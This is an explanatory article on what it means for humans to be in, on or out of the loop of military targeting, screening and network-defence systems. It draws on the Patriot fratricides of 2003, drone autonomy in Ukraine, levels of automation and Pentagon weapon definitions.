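# Humans in, on and out of the loop of military and security data systems, and which humans are meant

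## The loop and the systems it describes

A human in the loop is a person whose approval a machine needs before it acts. A person on the loop can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead, and a person out of the loop can neither approve the action nor stop it in time. The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. Armed forces, intelligence services and border agencies now use all three terms to describe what people do in systems that sort data, nominate targets, flag travellers and act in computer networks.

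The loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. In a heated house, a sensor reads the temperature, a controller compares the reading with the temperature somebody has chosen (the set-point), and a switch turns the boiler on or off. The room warms or cools, and the sensor takes a new reading. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action becomes input to the next. A boiler on a timer runs in an open loop because it burns from six to eight in the morning whatever the weather. If the thermostat is removed and a resident watches a thermometer and works the switch by hand, the loop has a human in it. When the thermostat is put back, the resident is out of the loop but not quite out of the system, since somebody still had to choose the set-point.

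An automatic machine, such as a thermostat, carries out a task by steps that people have specified beforehand. An autonomous machine chooses its own steps towards a goal, in conditions that its designers did not list individually. The difference is one of degree, and writers on military AI often do not try to measure it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's history and critique of the phrase, treats autonomy as a capability that AI makes possible and mostly uses the two terms interchangeably. Neither term determines whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. A very sophisticated drone may wait for human permission before each action, while nobody can stop a landmine, which has almost no autonomy, once someone steps on it.

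### From the autopilot to the air force

In February 1965, M. J. Pedelty of the American University in Washington delivered a report to NASA titled *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*. It divided control systems into closed loops "without a human in the loop" and systems that contained one. The report doesn't define the phrase, so engineers presumably knew it already. Designers left the human out only where they understood a system thoroughly and could write down simple criteria for its performance. In other systems, a person had to supply judgment and adaptation.

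Pedelty also described how work passes from humans to machines. Engineers first get a system working with a human in the loop, then establish what the human does to control it, then design machinery that does the same. If the machinery is precise and reliable enough, it can replace the human; otherwise the human stays, with less tedious work and more attention to spare. Pedelty's example was the autopilot, which kept the aircraft steady in roll, pitch and heading, and perhaps followed a radio beam, while the pilot planned the flight and looked out for storms, obstructions and other aircraft. Pedelty also saw a risk that human skill would decay without practice, and asked for research on how far it does, thinking of an astronaut who must handle re-entry after a very long voyage. Anyone who supervises a machine that seldom needs help has the same problem.

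On this account, the person is in the loop because the machine is not good enough yet, not for reasons of accountability or law. Officials today mostly use the phrase for a different purpose. DiNapoli's examples include a 2024 White House framework that forbids federal agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. They also include a statement by Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI, who presents the human in the loop as a means of keeping the agency's AI in line with its mission and the law. An argument from accuracy alone therefore addresses only part of what people now mean by the phrase, since a better autopilot would remove Pedelty's reason for keeping the pilot but not obviously the White House's reason for keeping a human involved in the nuclear decision.

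The military also has its own loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who retired in 1975, described conflict as a contest between cycles of observation, orientation (making sense of what one observes), decision and action, usually shortened to OODA. Grant Hammond, who edited the briefings published as Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), recalls that commanders and news anchors credited an American victory to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle", a phrase of Boyd's. A thermostat that reacts slowly only leaves a room cold for a while. In Boyd's cycle, delay matters relative to an opponent who is also observing and acting, so the seconds a person spends approving something become a military disadvantage.

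It is not clear that Boyd shared this popular reading. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a page on the website Slightly East of New, whose editor worked with Boyd on some of the drafts, Boyd was speaking of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but still described a straight sequence of four steps in 1989. The page dates his drawing of the loop with its feedback paths to the early 1990s. In Boyd's finished diagram, previous experience, cultural traditions and new information all feed into orientation, which steers observation and action.

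Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's close associates, explains the consequence on the same site with two imaginary adversaries. A spends months persuading B that an attack will come at point 2, checks that B believes it, and then strikes at point 1. B has the faster cycle and uses it to rush to the wrong place. Spinney says Boyd would have called A the quicker of the two. Speed helps the side that understands the situation. A machine working from a false picture reaches the wrong action sooner, and so does a person with no time to question the picture.

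American planners adopted this emphasis on speed. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) forecasts that by 2047 technology could shorten the OODA loop to micro- or nanoseconds, and that the loop would become a "perceive and act" vector. The new name omits orientation, which Spinney considers by far the most important step. Humans would then increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The planners also hoped to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 percent by putting one pilot in charge of several aircraft.

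The planners attached conditions. Political and military leaders would first have to resolve the legal and ethical questions about machines that make lethal decisions. Commanders would set the degree of autonomy by type of mission and sometimes by phase. Humans monitoring a mission would be able to override the system "instantaneously". This last promise is hard to reconcile with the forecast, because a supervisor cannot override a decision that takes a microsecond and can at most change what the system does next. Supervision also needs a working radio link, and the Air Force conceded in the same plan that no communication system can guarantee that a message arrives. The service replaced the plan in February 2014 with *RPA Vector* (2014), so the older text is evidence of how the idea took hold, not of current policy.

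At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 13 February 2020, eleven years after the flight plan, Senator Gary Peters asked whether the United States would be at a tactical disadvantage if it required human involvement in its decision chain and its adversaries did not. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the forces that watch for missiles and bombers approaching North America, answered that the military had to move from a human in the loop, and from systems in which "the human is the loop", to a human on the loop. Only then, he said, could it decide "at the speed of relevance". He made an exception for key areas in which humans must decide for ethical and moral reasons, but did not list them. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported the remark as part of a wish to automate detection against faster and more powerful weapons. The general's formula covered both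 detecting a missile and deciding what to do about it, which are different decisions.

In the Washington Times (2024), Matt Strohmeyer, an American colonel, used the phrase "the human is the loop" for work in which people perform every step, such as an official gathering information by email and telephone to make a set of slides. The newspaper's example of a human in the loop was Israel's Iron Dome, which detects a rocket and predicts its path before a person decides whether to fire an interceptor. Its example of a human on the loop was naval defences that can track and fire on incoming missiles without an order. In the same article Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said of having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

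The movement has not all been in one direction. DiNapoli recounts that in 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones told reporters that the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop. DiNapoli wants the Defense Department to drop the phrase.

### Three kinds of system

Missile defence is easy to picture because the object on the radar is a missile. Most data systems that armed forces and security agencies use are less clear-cut. They fall roughly into three kinds.

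| Kind of system | What goes in | What comes out | What the last step does to somebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that nominates targets | Drone and satellite images, radar returns, intercepted calls, phone locations | A list of people, vehicles or buildings, with positions and often a ranking | A strike kills or injures people or destroys a building |
| Software that searches or scores personal data | Travel bookings, visa files, messages, call records, face images, watchlists | A match, a risk score or a flag against a named person | An officer questions, searches, detains or turns away that person, or puts him or her under surveillance |
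| Software that attacks or defends networks | Network traffic, log files, program code, lists of known weaknesses | An alert, or a command to block, copy, alter or delete | Somebody loses data, access or a service, sometimes a bystander whose computer lies on the route |

Targeting and screening software usually stops at a recommendation. It then serves as a decision-support system, which sorts data and ranks options while a person formally decides. Pedelty already had a category for this, data systems in which "man provided the final decision-making function". Network software more often takes the last step itself, since an intrusion can spread faster than an analyst can read about it. One system's output can also become another's input. A phone number that a surveillance program flags may turn up months later in the data behind a target list, and the analyst may not know why it was flagged.

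These systems differ in how far their mistakes can be corrected. An administrator can reconnect a server that the software wrongly cut off, and a traveller can at least complain about a wrongful search, but nobody can undo a military strike.

### How a score becomes an alert

In all three kinds of system a model commonly stands between the data and the person. A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. The software first turns each record (a traveller, a patch of an image, a network connection) into a row of numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, for instance the number of days between booking and departure. In the simplest kind of model it then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

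s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The sum s is the score. Somebody has also set a threshold t, and the software raises an alert whenever s is at least t.

The weights come from training. People collect examples and label them "hostile vehicle" or "not a hostile vehicle", and a procedure adjusts the weights until the examples with the first label tend to score high. Pedelty began a computer simulation of this sort in 1959. It exposed an adaptive threshold element, an early artificial neuron, to images of squares until it responded to images that were only nearly square. The square stood for a perfect radar return from a target and the near-square for a noisy one. The training examples alone do not determine how nearly square an image must be to count as a target, because that depends on whether one considers it worse to miss an aircraft or to fire at something harmless, such as a cloud.

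Half a century later, the U.S. Air Force described target recognition systems that usually matched sensor data against templates of the expected target, and that became slower and more complex as the number of target types grew. Present-day neural networks have millions or billions of weights instead of a handful. But when their output triggers an alert, the system normally still compares a number with a cut-off, or ranks the results and ends the list at some point.

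A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the alert threshold. Suppose a million travellers cross a border and the agency wants to stop 100 of them. At a low threshold, the model flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else. That makes 10,089 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred is correct. The agency has too few officers to handle them, so it raises the threshold. Now the model flags 60 of the 100 and 0.1 percent of the rest, which makes about 1,060 alerts, and roughly one in eighteen is correct. The officers can manage this number, and some 9,000 fewer innocent travellers are searched, but the number of wanted people who get through rises from 10 to 40.

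A conscientious officer may approve or reject every one of those 1,060 alerts, and the agency can truthfully say that it has a human in the loop. But whoever moved the threshold made the trade-off between 30 missed suspects and 9,000 spared travellers, perhaps in an afternoon and perhaps with only staffing in mind. The officer had no part in that decision and cannot correct it from the screen, because the people below the threshold never appear there. The training examples were labelled even earlier. If those labelled "suspicious" were mostly trips to two or three countries, the model has learned to flag travel to those countries, and changing t will not fix that.

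The same goes for a target list or a network alarm. By the time an alert reaches a person, other people have made a good part of the decision. So it is worth asking of any such system whether the person can approve the action beforehand, can stop it once it is under way, or comes in too late to do either, and who that person is. It could be the officer at the screen, the commander who asked for more targets, the engineer who set the threshold, the labeller who decided what a hostile vehicle looks like, or the traveller at the gate.

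## In, on and out of the loop

A widely used set of definitions for the three positions comes from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report in which the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. To show which weapons the ban would cover, the report sorts military robots by the part a person plays. A robot with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force "only with a human command". A robot with a human on the loop does so under an operator who can override it. A robot with the human out of the loop does so "without any human input or interaction".

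A quicker way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the weapon doesn't fire, the operator is in the loop. If it does fire, the operator is on the loop if they could have stopped it, and out of the loop if they couldn't. Similarly, if security software will disconnect a server in one minute unless an analyst objects, the analyst is on the loop for that disconnection.

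Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop can depend on the mode a weapon is in, so a catalogue entry for the weapon isn't enough to tell. The Washington Times used Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence, as its example of a human in the loop. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, two international lawyers at the US Naval War College who argue against a ban, list Iron Dome among the supervised systems. They add that it can run automatically on programmed parameters while an operator stands by to intervene, which puts the human on the loop. Both descriptions can be right, for different settings. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun that the country began testing along its northern border in 2010, needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

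### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale long before the campaign. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. They were studying how people on the surface control vehicles, mechanical arms and sensors under water. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints the levels as a 2000 paper worded them. The last two columns of the table below show the results of the do-nothing test.

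| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action | In the loop (the person does all the work) |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action | In the loop |
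| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action | Usually out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Action | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Action | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Action | Out of the loop |

The most important distinction is between levels 5 and 6. According to PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page by and for petroleum engineers, the computer performs an action "if human approves" at level 5 and "unless human disapproves" at level 6.

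The terms fit the scale less closely elsewhere. Half the scale falls under "in the loop", although the person's work varies greatly across those levels. An officer has the same formal power at levels 2 and 4, but sees every option at level 2 and can compare them. At level 4 the officer sees only one, and has to imagine the alternatives to have any reason for refusing it. Level 7 is also hard to place, because the computer tells the person only after it has acted. Being told then is useless if the action is a single shot, but somebody could still cut short a long burst of fire or the slow copying of a database.

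The scale also describes one decision at a time, and most systems make several. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworked the levels and separated four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software might find and rank vehicles by itself, then wait for a person to decide whether to fire at them.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to placing systems on a single scale from human control to computer control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he separates the amount of automation from the amount of human control and proposes that designers aim for high levels of both. The thermostat fits his point, since the resident still chooses the temperature. The do-nothing test is compatible with this view because it identifies only whose inaction stops what, not how much is automated.

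### The Pentagon's categories

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons differently. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a 2012 version, and the White House ordered a further update in 2026. The directive defines a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon lets the operator intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

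Schmitt and Thurnher equated "in the loop" with semi-autonomous, "on the loop" with supervised, and "out of the loop" with fully autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis in Just Security, an American outlet on national security law, says only that the two sets of terms "roughly" correspond. The more cautious reading is better for several reasons.

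The Pentagon's categories overlap, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, because its term "autonomous weapon system" includes supervised weapons. A person may therefore still be able to stop a weapon that an American official calls autonomous. The campaigners' own term, "fully autonomous weapon", covers every weapon with no human in or on the loop, as well as some with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of it.

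The Department of Defense classifies "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, including some that find their target only after launch. With these, the crew relies on tactics to make sure that nothing except the intended target is inside the area the missile's seeker will search. The pilot is in the loop for the launch decision because the missile can't be launched without the pilot. After launch, nobody can call the missile back, so the pilot is out of the loop for the rest of the flight.

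How much the pilot has decided by then depends on what counts as a specific target group. Under the directive, it can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Schmitt and Thurnher used the broader phrase "categories of targets", which would let an operator choose a type of vehicle and leave the machine to select individual ones. Even the directive's stricter wording is hard to apply when the targets move. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that the operator selected these targets in any useful sense.

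The categories also mix what a weapon can do with how its owner intends to use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop". According to Just Security, its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. Both descriptions are of the same hardware. For approval purposes, the Department of Defense treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, which is sensible because someone can change the mode later. Some weapons, including landmines, fall outside the directive.

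### How long a veto takes

A person on the loop has a veto, and a veto takes time. The operator must notice that the system is about to act (n), judge whether it should (j) and halt it (h), which includes the delay before the command takes effect. All of this has to fit into the intervention window W, the time between the moment a person can notice the planned action and the moment it can no longer be stopped:

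n + j + h ≤ W

In a hypothetical case, an operator needs 3 seconds to notice a warning, 4 seconds to judge whether the target is hostile and 2 seconds to halt the weapon, for a total of 9 seconds. If the weapon fires 8 seconds after the warning appears, the command to halt it takes effect one second too late. The operator has a screen, a stop button and a formal duty to use them, and so is nominally on the loop, but is out of it in practice because he or she has no effective control.

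A better alarm that cut noticing from 3 seconds to 2 would just make the veto possible, but a slow satellite link or a second target would make it impossible again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the window is 20 seconds and several warnings appear at once. The operator needs the same 3 seconds to notice them all, 4 seconds to judge each and 2 to halt one. The operator then has time to act on the third target (3 + 12 + 2 = 17) but not the fourth (3 + 16 + 2 = 21). An air force that puts one supervisor in charge of more machines therefore changes the supervisor's position even if it doesn't change the software.

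If a person in the loop runs out of time, the weapon doesn't fire and an incoming rocket may hit the base, whereas if a person on the loop runs out of time, the weapon fires and may hit something it shouldn't. Armed forces therefore prefer a veto to an approval in missile defence, where they expect most of the targets to be real and missing one can do serious harm. This reasoning is much weaker where most alerts are false.

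The inequality is only a minimum. A person can satisfy it by reducing j to zero and accepting every machine proposal, and a person with plenty of time may still lack the information or authority to refuse. The Department of Defense directive requires designers to give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules help with n and h, but the directive sets no minimum time for j.

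### C-RAM and Patriot

The Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) leaves almost no time for judgment. It shoots down rockets and shells with a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun and is a land-based version of the Phalanx, which has defended American warships against missiles since 1980. The US Army first deployed C-RAM at bases in Iraq in 2005. By the time of the 2012 report, 22 of these systems had reportedly made more than 100 interceptions.

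Accounts of the operator's role conflict. Human Rights Watch cites an Army publication in which a human operator certifies the target, which would put the operator in the loop. It also quotes P. W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who says that the operator "really only exercises veto power", has half a second to use it, and seldom wants to challenge the machine. That would put the operator on the loop. But a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. If Singer's figure is right, that leaves about a quarter of a second to identify the object, doubt the computer and decide to overrule it. Nobody can do that reliably, so under either description the operator is out of the loop for the individual burst of fire. Singer's figure does not come from a published trial, but even several times as long would hardly change the conclusion.

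People at the base could still hold the gun's fire in advance. If they know that a friendly helicopter is due in ten minutes, for example, they have minutes to decide. Singer likewise says that humans contribute mainly through the initial programming. Germany's Mantis, a comparable gun, can fire 4.5 seconds after it detects a target about three kilometres away. Its operator "only has to monitor" the process, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator had any power to stop it.

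Under the Pentagon's rules, supervised weapons that defend a manned base or ship against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles need no special approval from senior officials. There is a case for this exemption, since the targets are objects and soldiers might otherwise die. But it applies where human supervisors have the least time to intervene.

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crews have more time, but Patriots still shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Schmitt and Thurnher class the system as human-supervised, but a crew can run it semi-automatically, so that a person orders each launch, or automatically, so that it launches unless a person stops it.

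On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base and killed the two airmen. According to the board of inquiry findings that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's crew had seen a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, apparently coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, launched.

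The crew was in the loop for that launch, and a minute is a long time by the arithmetic above, but they lacked information. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because its programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world, not on the threat from Iraq. The battery was also short of communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider airspace. The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Doing nothing would have been the right decision, but it was a hard one to make while the screen showed a missile heading for the crew.

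On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the crew saw a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the launchers were on standby when an officer ordered the crew to bring them to readiness. The system was in automatic mode, and it fired although nobody had ordered it to. On standby, the launchers would not fire if the crew did nothing, but once they were ready, they would. If Scharre is right, an order that the officer intended as a preparation moved the crew from in the loop to on it, and they did not realize this until the missiles launched.

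A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported in January 2005. It criticised the equipment used to tell friend from foe, poor information-sharing between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It wanted more operator involvement and control. That remedy suits the loss of the F/A-18 better than that of the Tornado, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already made the decision to fire and needed a reason to doubt what the screen showed.

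### Drones that lose their link

Both Patriot crews sat close to their launchers, but a drone's operator depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Schmitt and Thurnher note that an unmanned system tethered to an operator stops working when the link is cut. This is the do-nothing test with a human in the loop, where no attack follows because no approval arrives. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead, because the drone receives no veto, just as when the operator has no objection. Jamming therefore puts that operator out of the loop while the drone remains armed.

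This gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. Just Security describes two cases from 2025. In one, Russia deployed a drone in February called the V2U, which can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets where no radio control is possible. If so, no human chooses what it hits after launch. The evidence is thin, however. The description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is describing an enemy weapon, and finding a capability in a drone does not show how its users set it on a given day.

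The other case is Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in June 2025. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones had software to correct their course after losing the signal, pick out and rank targets with a camera, and detonate on impact. A description of this equipment doesn't establish how many drones lost the signal or what those drones then did by themselves. Even if all of them lost it, the operators had been in the loop when they chose the target groups. They would then have been out of the loop for the last stretch, as a pilot is after launching a fire-and-forget missile, though a drone that ranks targets by itself leaves more undecided at launch than a missile locked on to one aircraft.

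An older dispute suggests that such questions may stay open. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that hunted retreating fighters and supply convoys in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the attacks were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. A witness who sees a drone strike a lorry cannot tell whether a person chose the target beforehand.

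### Losing track of events

So far, "out of the loop" has described a design that gives nobody a say. The term has a second meaning in research on how people work with machines. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, used it to describe supervisors who lose track of events while watching a machine do the work, then perform badly when it fails and they have to take over.

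The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris compared how people performed after automation failed, when they had been working at five different levels of automation. Gawron summarises the levels: no automation, a system that only made suggestions, one that acted if the person agreed, one that acted unless the person vetoed it, and full automation. People who had worked with manual control gave the highest share of correct responses, and those who had worked with full automation gave the lowest.

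Gawron reports a similar pattern among pilots. In a 2014 simulator study, 18 airline pilots said that 21 percent of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when a flight went to plan, against 7 percent when it did not. In another study from the same year, 16 pilots who had relied on automation could still scan their instruments and fly by hand, but the cognitive skills on which a veto depends had suffered more.

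A person can be out of the loop in one sense but not the other. Someone watching a fire-and-forget missile on a video feed may understand what is about to happen but be unable to stop it, while an operator with a working stop button may not be paying attention. Inattention can also remove the ability to intervene, because it lengthens n and j, the times needed to notice and to judge. An alert operator who needs 7 seconds in all can act within an 8-second window. After four quiet hours, the same operator may need 10 seconds and would then be out of the loop in both senses, even though the weapon has not changed.

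The remedies differ as well. Engineers can add an approval step or allow more time to intervene if the design gives nobody a say, but another control won't help much if the supervisor has lost track of what the system is doing. Endsley and David Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate levels of automation, which leave the person part of the work, as a way of keeping people involved. This approach takes staff and time, which armed forces hoped to save by moving people from in the loop to on it.

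It is uncertain how far this research applies to a command post. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and whether models based on levels of automation predict much. Their doubts are a good reason not to assume that a particular level of automation will keep a missile crew alert. An armed force that wants to know how long its supervisors take to notice, judge and halt would do better to measure them late in an uneventful shift, on the equipment they use.

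## Which decision the loop is drawn around

An armed force has to define what its supervisors are halting before it can measure how quickly they halt a weapon. It might be one shot, one flight or a whole operation, and a person using the same equipment can be in the loop for one of these and out of it for another.

The Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM), which entered service in 1991, is a simple case. A 2024 essay in Providence, an American magazine on religion and foreign policy, describes an attack with it. The fighter's radar detects an airborne object, called a "track". The pilot establishes that the track is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates the best course to intercept it.

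As with other fire-and-forget missiles, the pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the final course, which the missile chooses by itself. Few people would object to that, since a choice between two courses to the same aircraft doesn't change who dies. But between the launch and the final course, the missile picks up a track with its own radar, and that step could change who dies. The launch settles whom the missile will hit as long as the pilot's target is the only aircraft in the space the radar searches, but it may not if an airliner has strayed into that space.

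Decisions like these are nested, because the pilot sets limits and the missile determines whatever the pilot left open. The pilot also acts within earlier decisions, since a commander ordered the patrol and somebody wrote the rules for calling a track hostile. Whether the AMRAAM has a human in the loop depends on which of these decisions the speaker means.

### A swarm and a wingman

The AMRAAM fits two of the three labels. Joseph Chapa, a Defense Department official, argued in 2024 that a swarm of drones could fit all three. DiNapoli reports that Chapa took the "mother of all briefings", at which General Norman Schwarzkopf explained the ground campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, and applied it to an imaginary swarm of autonomous drones.

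In an invented example, humans can likewise be in, on and out of the loop during a single attack. A general approves a plan to send 200 drones against the artillery in a valley. The drones cannot launch without this approval, so the general is in the loop for the operation. A staff officer follows the swarm on a map and can recall it, so the officer is on the loop for the rest of the attack. One drone finds a gun and dives at it within three seconds, too fast for anybody to intervene, so everyone is out of the loop for that strike.

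The problem arises in a real programme, the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. These uncrewed jets will take direction from the pilot of a crewed fighter. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2022 that the crewed aircraft would be "essentially calling plays", as a coach in American football picks a manoeuvre and leaves the players to carry it out.

DiNapoli collects conflicting views on whether such a pilot is in, on or out of the loop. One might say the pilot is on the loop, since the order is some way removed from what the machine does. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. James Baker, a former judge who wrote a book on AI and national security, thinks a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine.

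Much of this disagreement disappears once each speaker says which decision they mean. Baker is talking about building and deploying the aircraft, and Rasmussen about what it does after the order. Whether the pilot is on the loop for a particular shot depends on whether the pilot can call it off in time, not on how remote the order was. The same test applies to DiNapoli's harder case, in which the uncrewed jet leaves its play to deal with an imminent threat to the fighter. Nobody ordered that response, but the pilot may still have time to object.

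Suppose the play is "clear the sky ahead" and the jet shoots down a helicopter. The pilot's defenders will say that the pilot approved this attack, and critics will say that the pilot approved a search and the machine chose the helicopter. Both sides may agree on every fact about the software and the radio link. The useful question is what the pilot knew when giving the order, and in particular whether the pilot expected the jet to find helicopters.

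### How wide to draw it

The narrowest boundary in common use encloses a single engagement. In talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, the Estonian and Finnish delegations used the phrase "the final interaction" for the last contact between a human and a weapon before it delivers force. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) quote the phrase in a working paper for a group of scholars who campaign for arms control. The timing of this interaction varies by weapon and how it is used. If an operator confirms each Patriot launch, it comes just before the missile leaves, but with a mine it comes when a soldier buries the weapon, perhaps years before anybody steps on it.

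The loop can also be drawn around a second unit, a mission or part of one. Michael Carey, who heads an American society for AI, proposes this in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). In Ukraine, he writes, drones make movement close to suicidal in a belt that one commander puts at about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. Jamming there routinely cuts the operator's link, and the human contribution often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from impact. Carey therefore wants commanders to make two decisions beforehand. They would select a program, which fixes the classes of target, the rules of engagement and the level of autonomy. They would also divide the map into cells, each with a maximum level of autonomy and an expiry time. A drone would carry the map and change its behaviour as it moved between cells.

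Carey calls the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead". This goes too far even by his own account, since he concedes that drones on fibre-optic cables have a link nobody can jam. His scheme also fits the old vocabulary quite well, because the commander is in the loop for activating a cell and usually out of it for each attack inside the cell. When the time runs out, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode, so the permission ends without the commander having to do anything.

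The Dutch "wider loop" also includes planning and the choice of targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV and the CAVV, argued that meaningful human control is always essential and that humans play a crucial role in the decisions before deployment. According to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017), the Dutch then held in the UN talks that humans keep control as long as they control the targeting criteria. On this view, a well-designed and tested weapon could, on many missions, select and attack targets with nobody watching and no "Confirm" or "Abort" button. Critics called this "set and forget".

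An article in The Conversation separates the two ends of this wide loop. It discusses remarks by Sir Roger Carr, chairman of the British arms maker BAE Systems, who objected to machines that decide "who to fight, how to fight and where to fight". In the policy loop, somebody or something makes the rules that define a target. In the firing loop, a weapon applies those rules, selects a target and attacks. These are the article's own terms, not British military doctrine. They are useful because a person can be in one loop and out of the other. The table applies them to four cases from the two articles and shows how a legal rule would affect each.

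| Weapon | Who makes the target rules (policy loop) | Human position in the firing loop | If the law demands approval of each attack | If a human anywhere in the wider loop is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, when an operator confirms each launch | Programmers | In | Legal | Legal |
| Phalanx naval gun, once activated | Programmers | On | Illegal | Legal |
| Anti-tank mine | Designers | Out | Illegal | Legal |
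| Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films | The machine | Out | Illegal | Illegal |

The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had humans in both loops, and somebody who looked only at its crew would miss the programmers' part in what went wrong.

The Strategist tries to measure the distinction by counting how many of three functions a weapon performs alone: defining a class of targets, selecting a target and engaging it. By this count the Patriot is one-third autonomous, and the Phalanx and the mine are two-thirds each. The Phalanx, which has an abort button, therefore gets the same score as a mine that nobody can stop, so the score doesn't show whether a human can stop the weapon, which is what separates on the loop from out of it.

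### Whether a wide loop excludes anything

Of the four cases in the table, only the fictional one fails the test of the wider loop. On Baker's view even Skynet would pass, since humans wrote its first code. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore call the Dutch approach overly permissive. They think any single formula for all weapons and all uses will be either too permissive or too restrictive. The table supports this, because requiring a human to approve each attack would outlaw guns that have protected ships for decades.

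Defenders of a wide loop need not accept every weapon. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines control by its result. It says people should take whatever human or technical measures keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law, which "may or may not" require a human in or on the loop. Armed forces may use an autonomous weapon only to the extent that they can show it operates within those constraints. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it. It argues that a weapon with nobody in its firing loop can extend its user's will and so be under meaningful human control.

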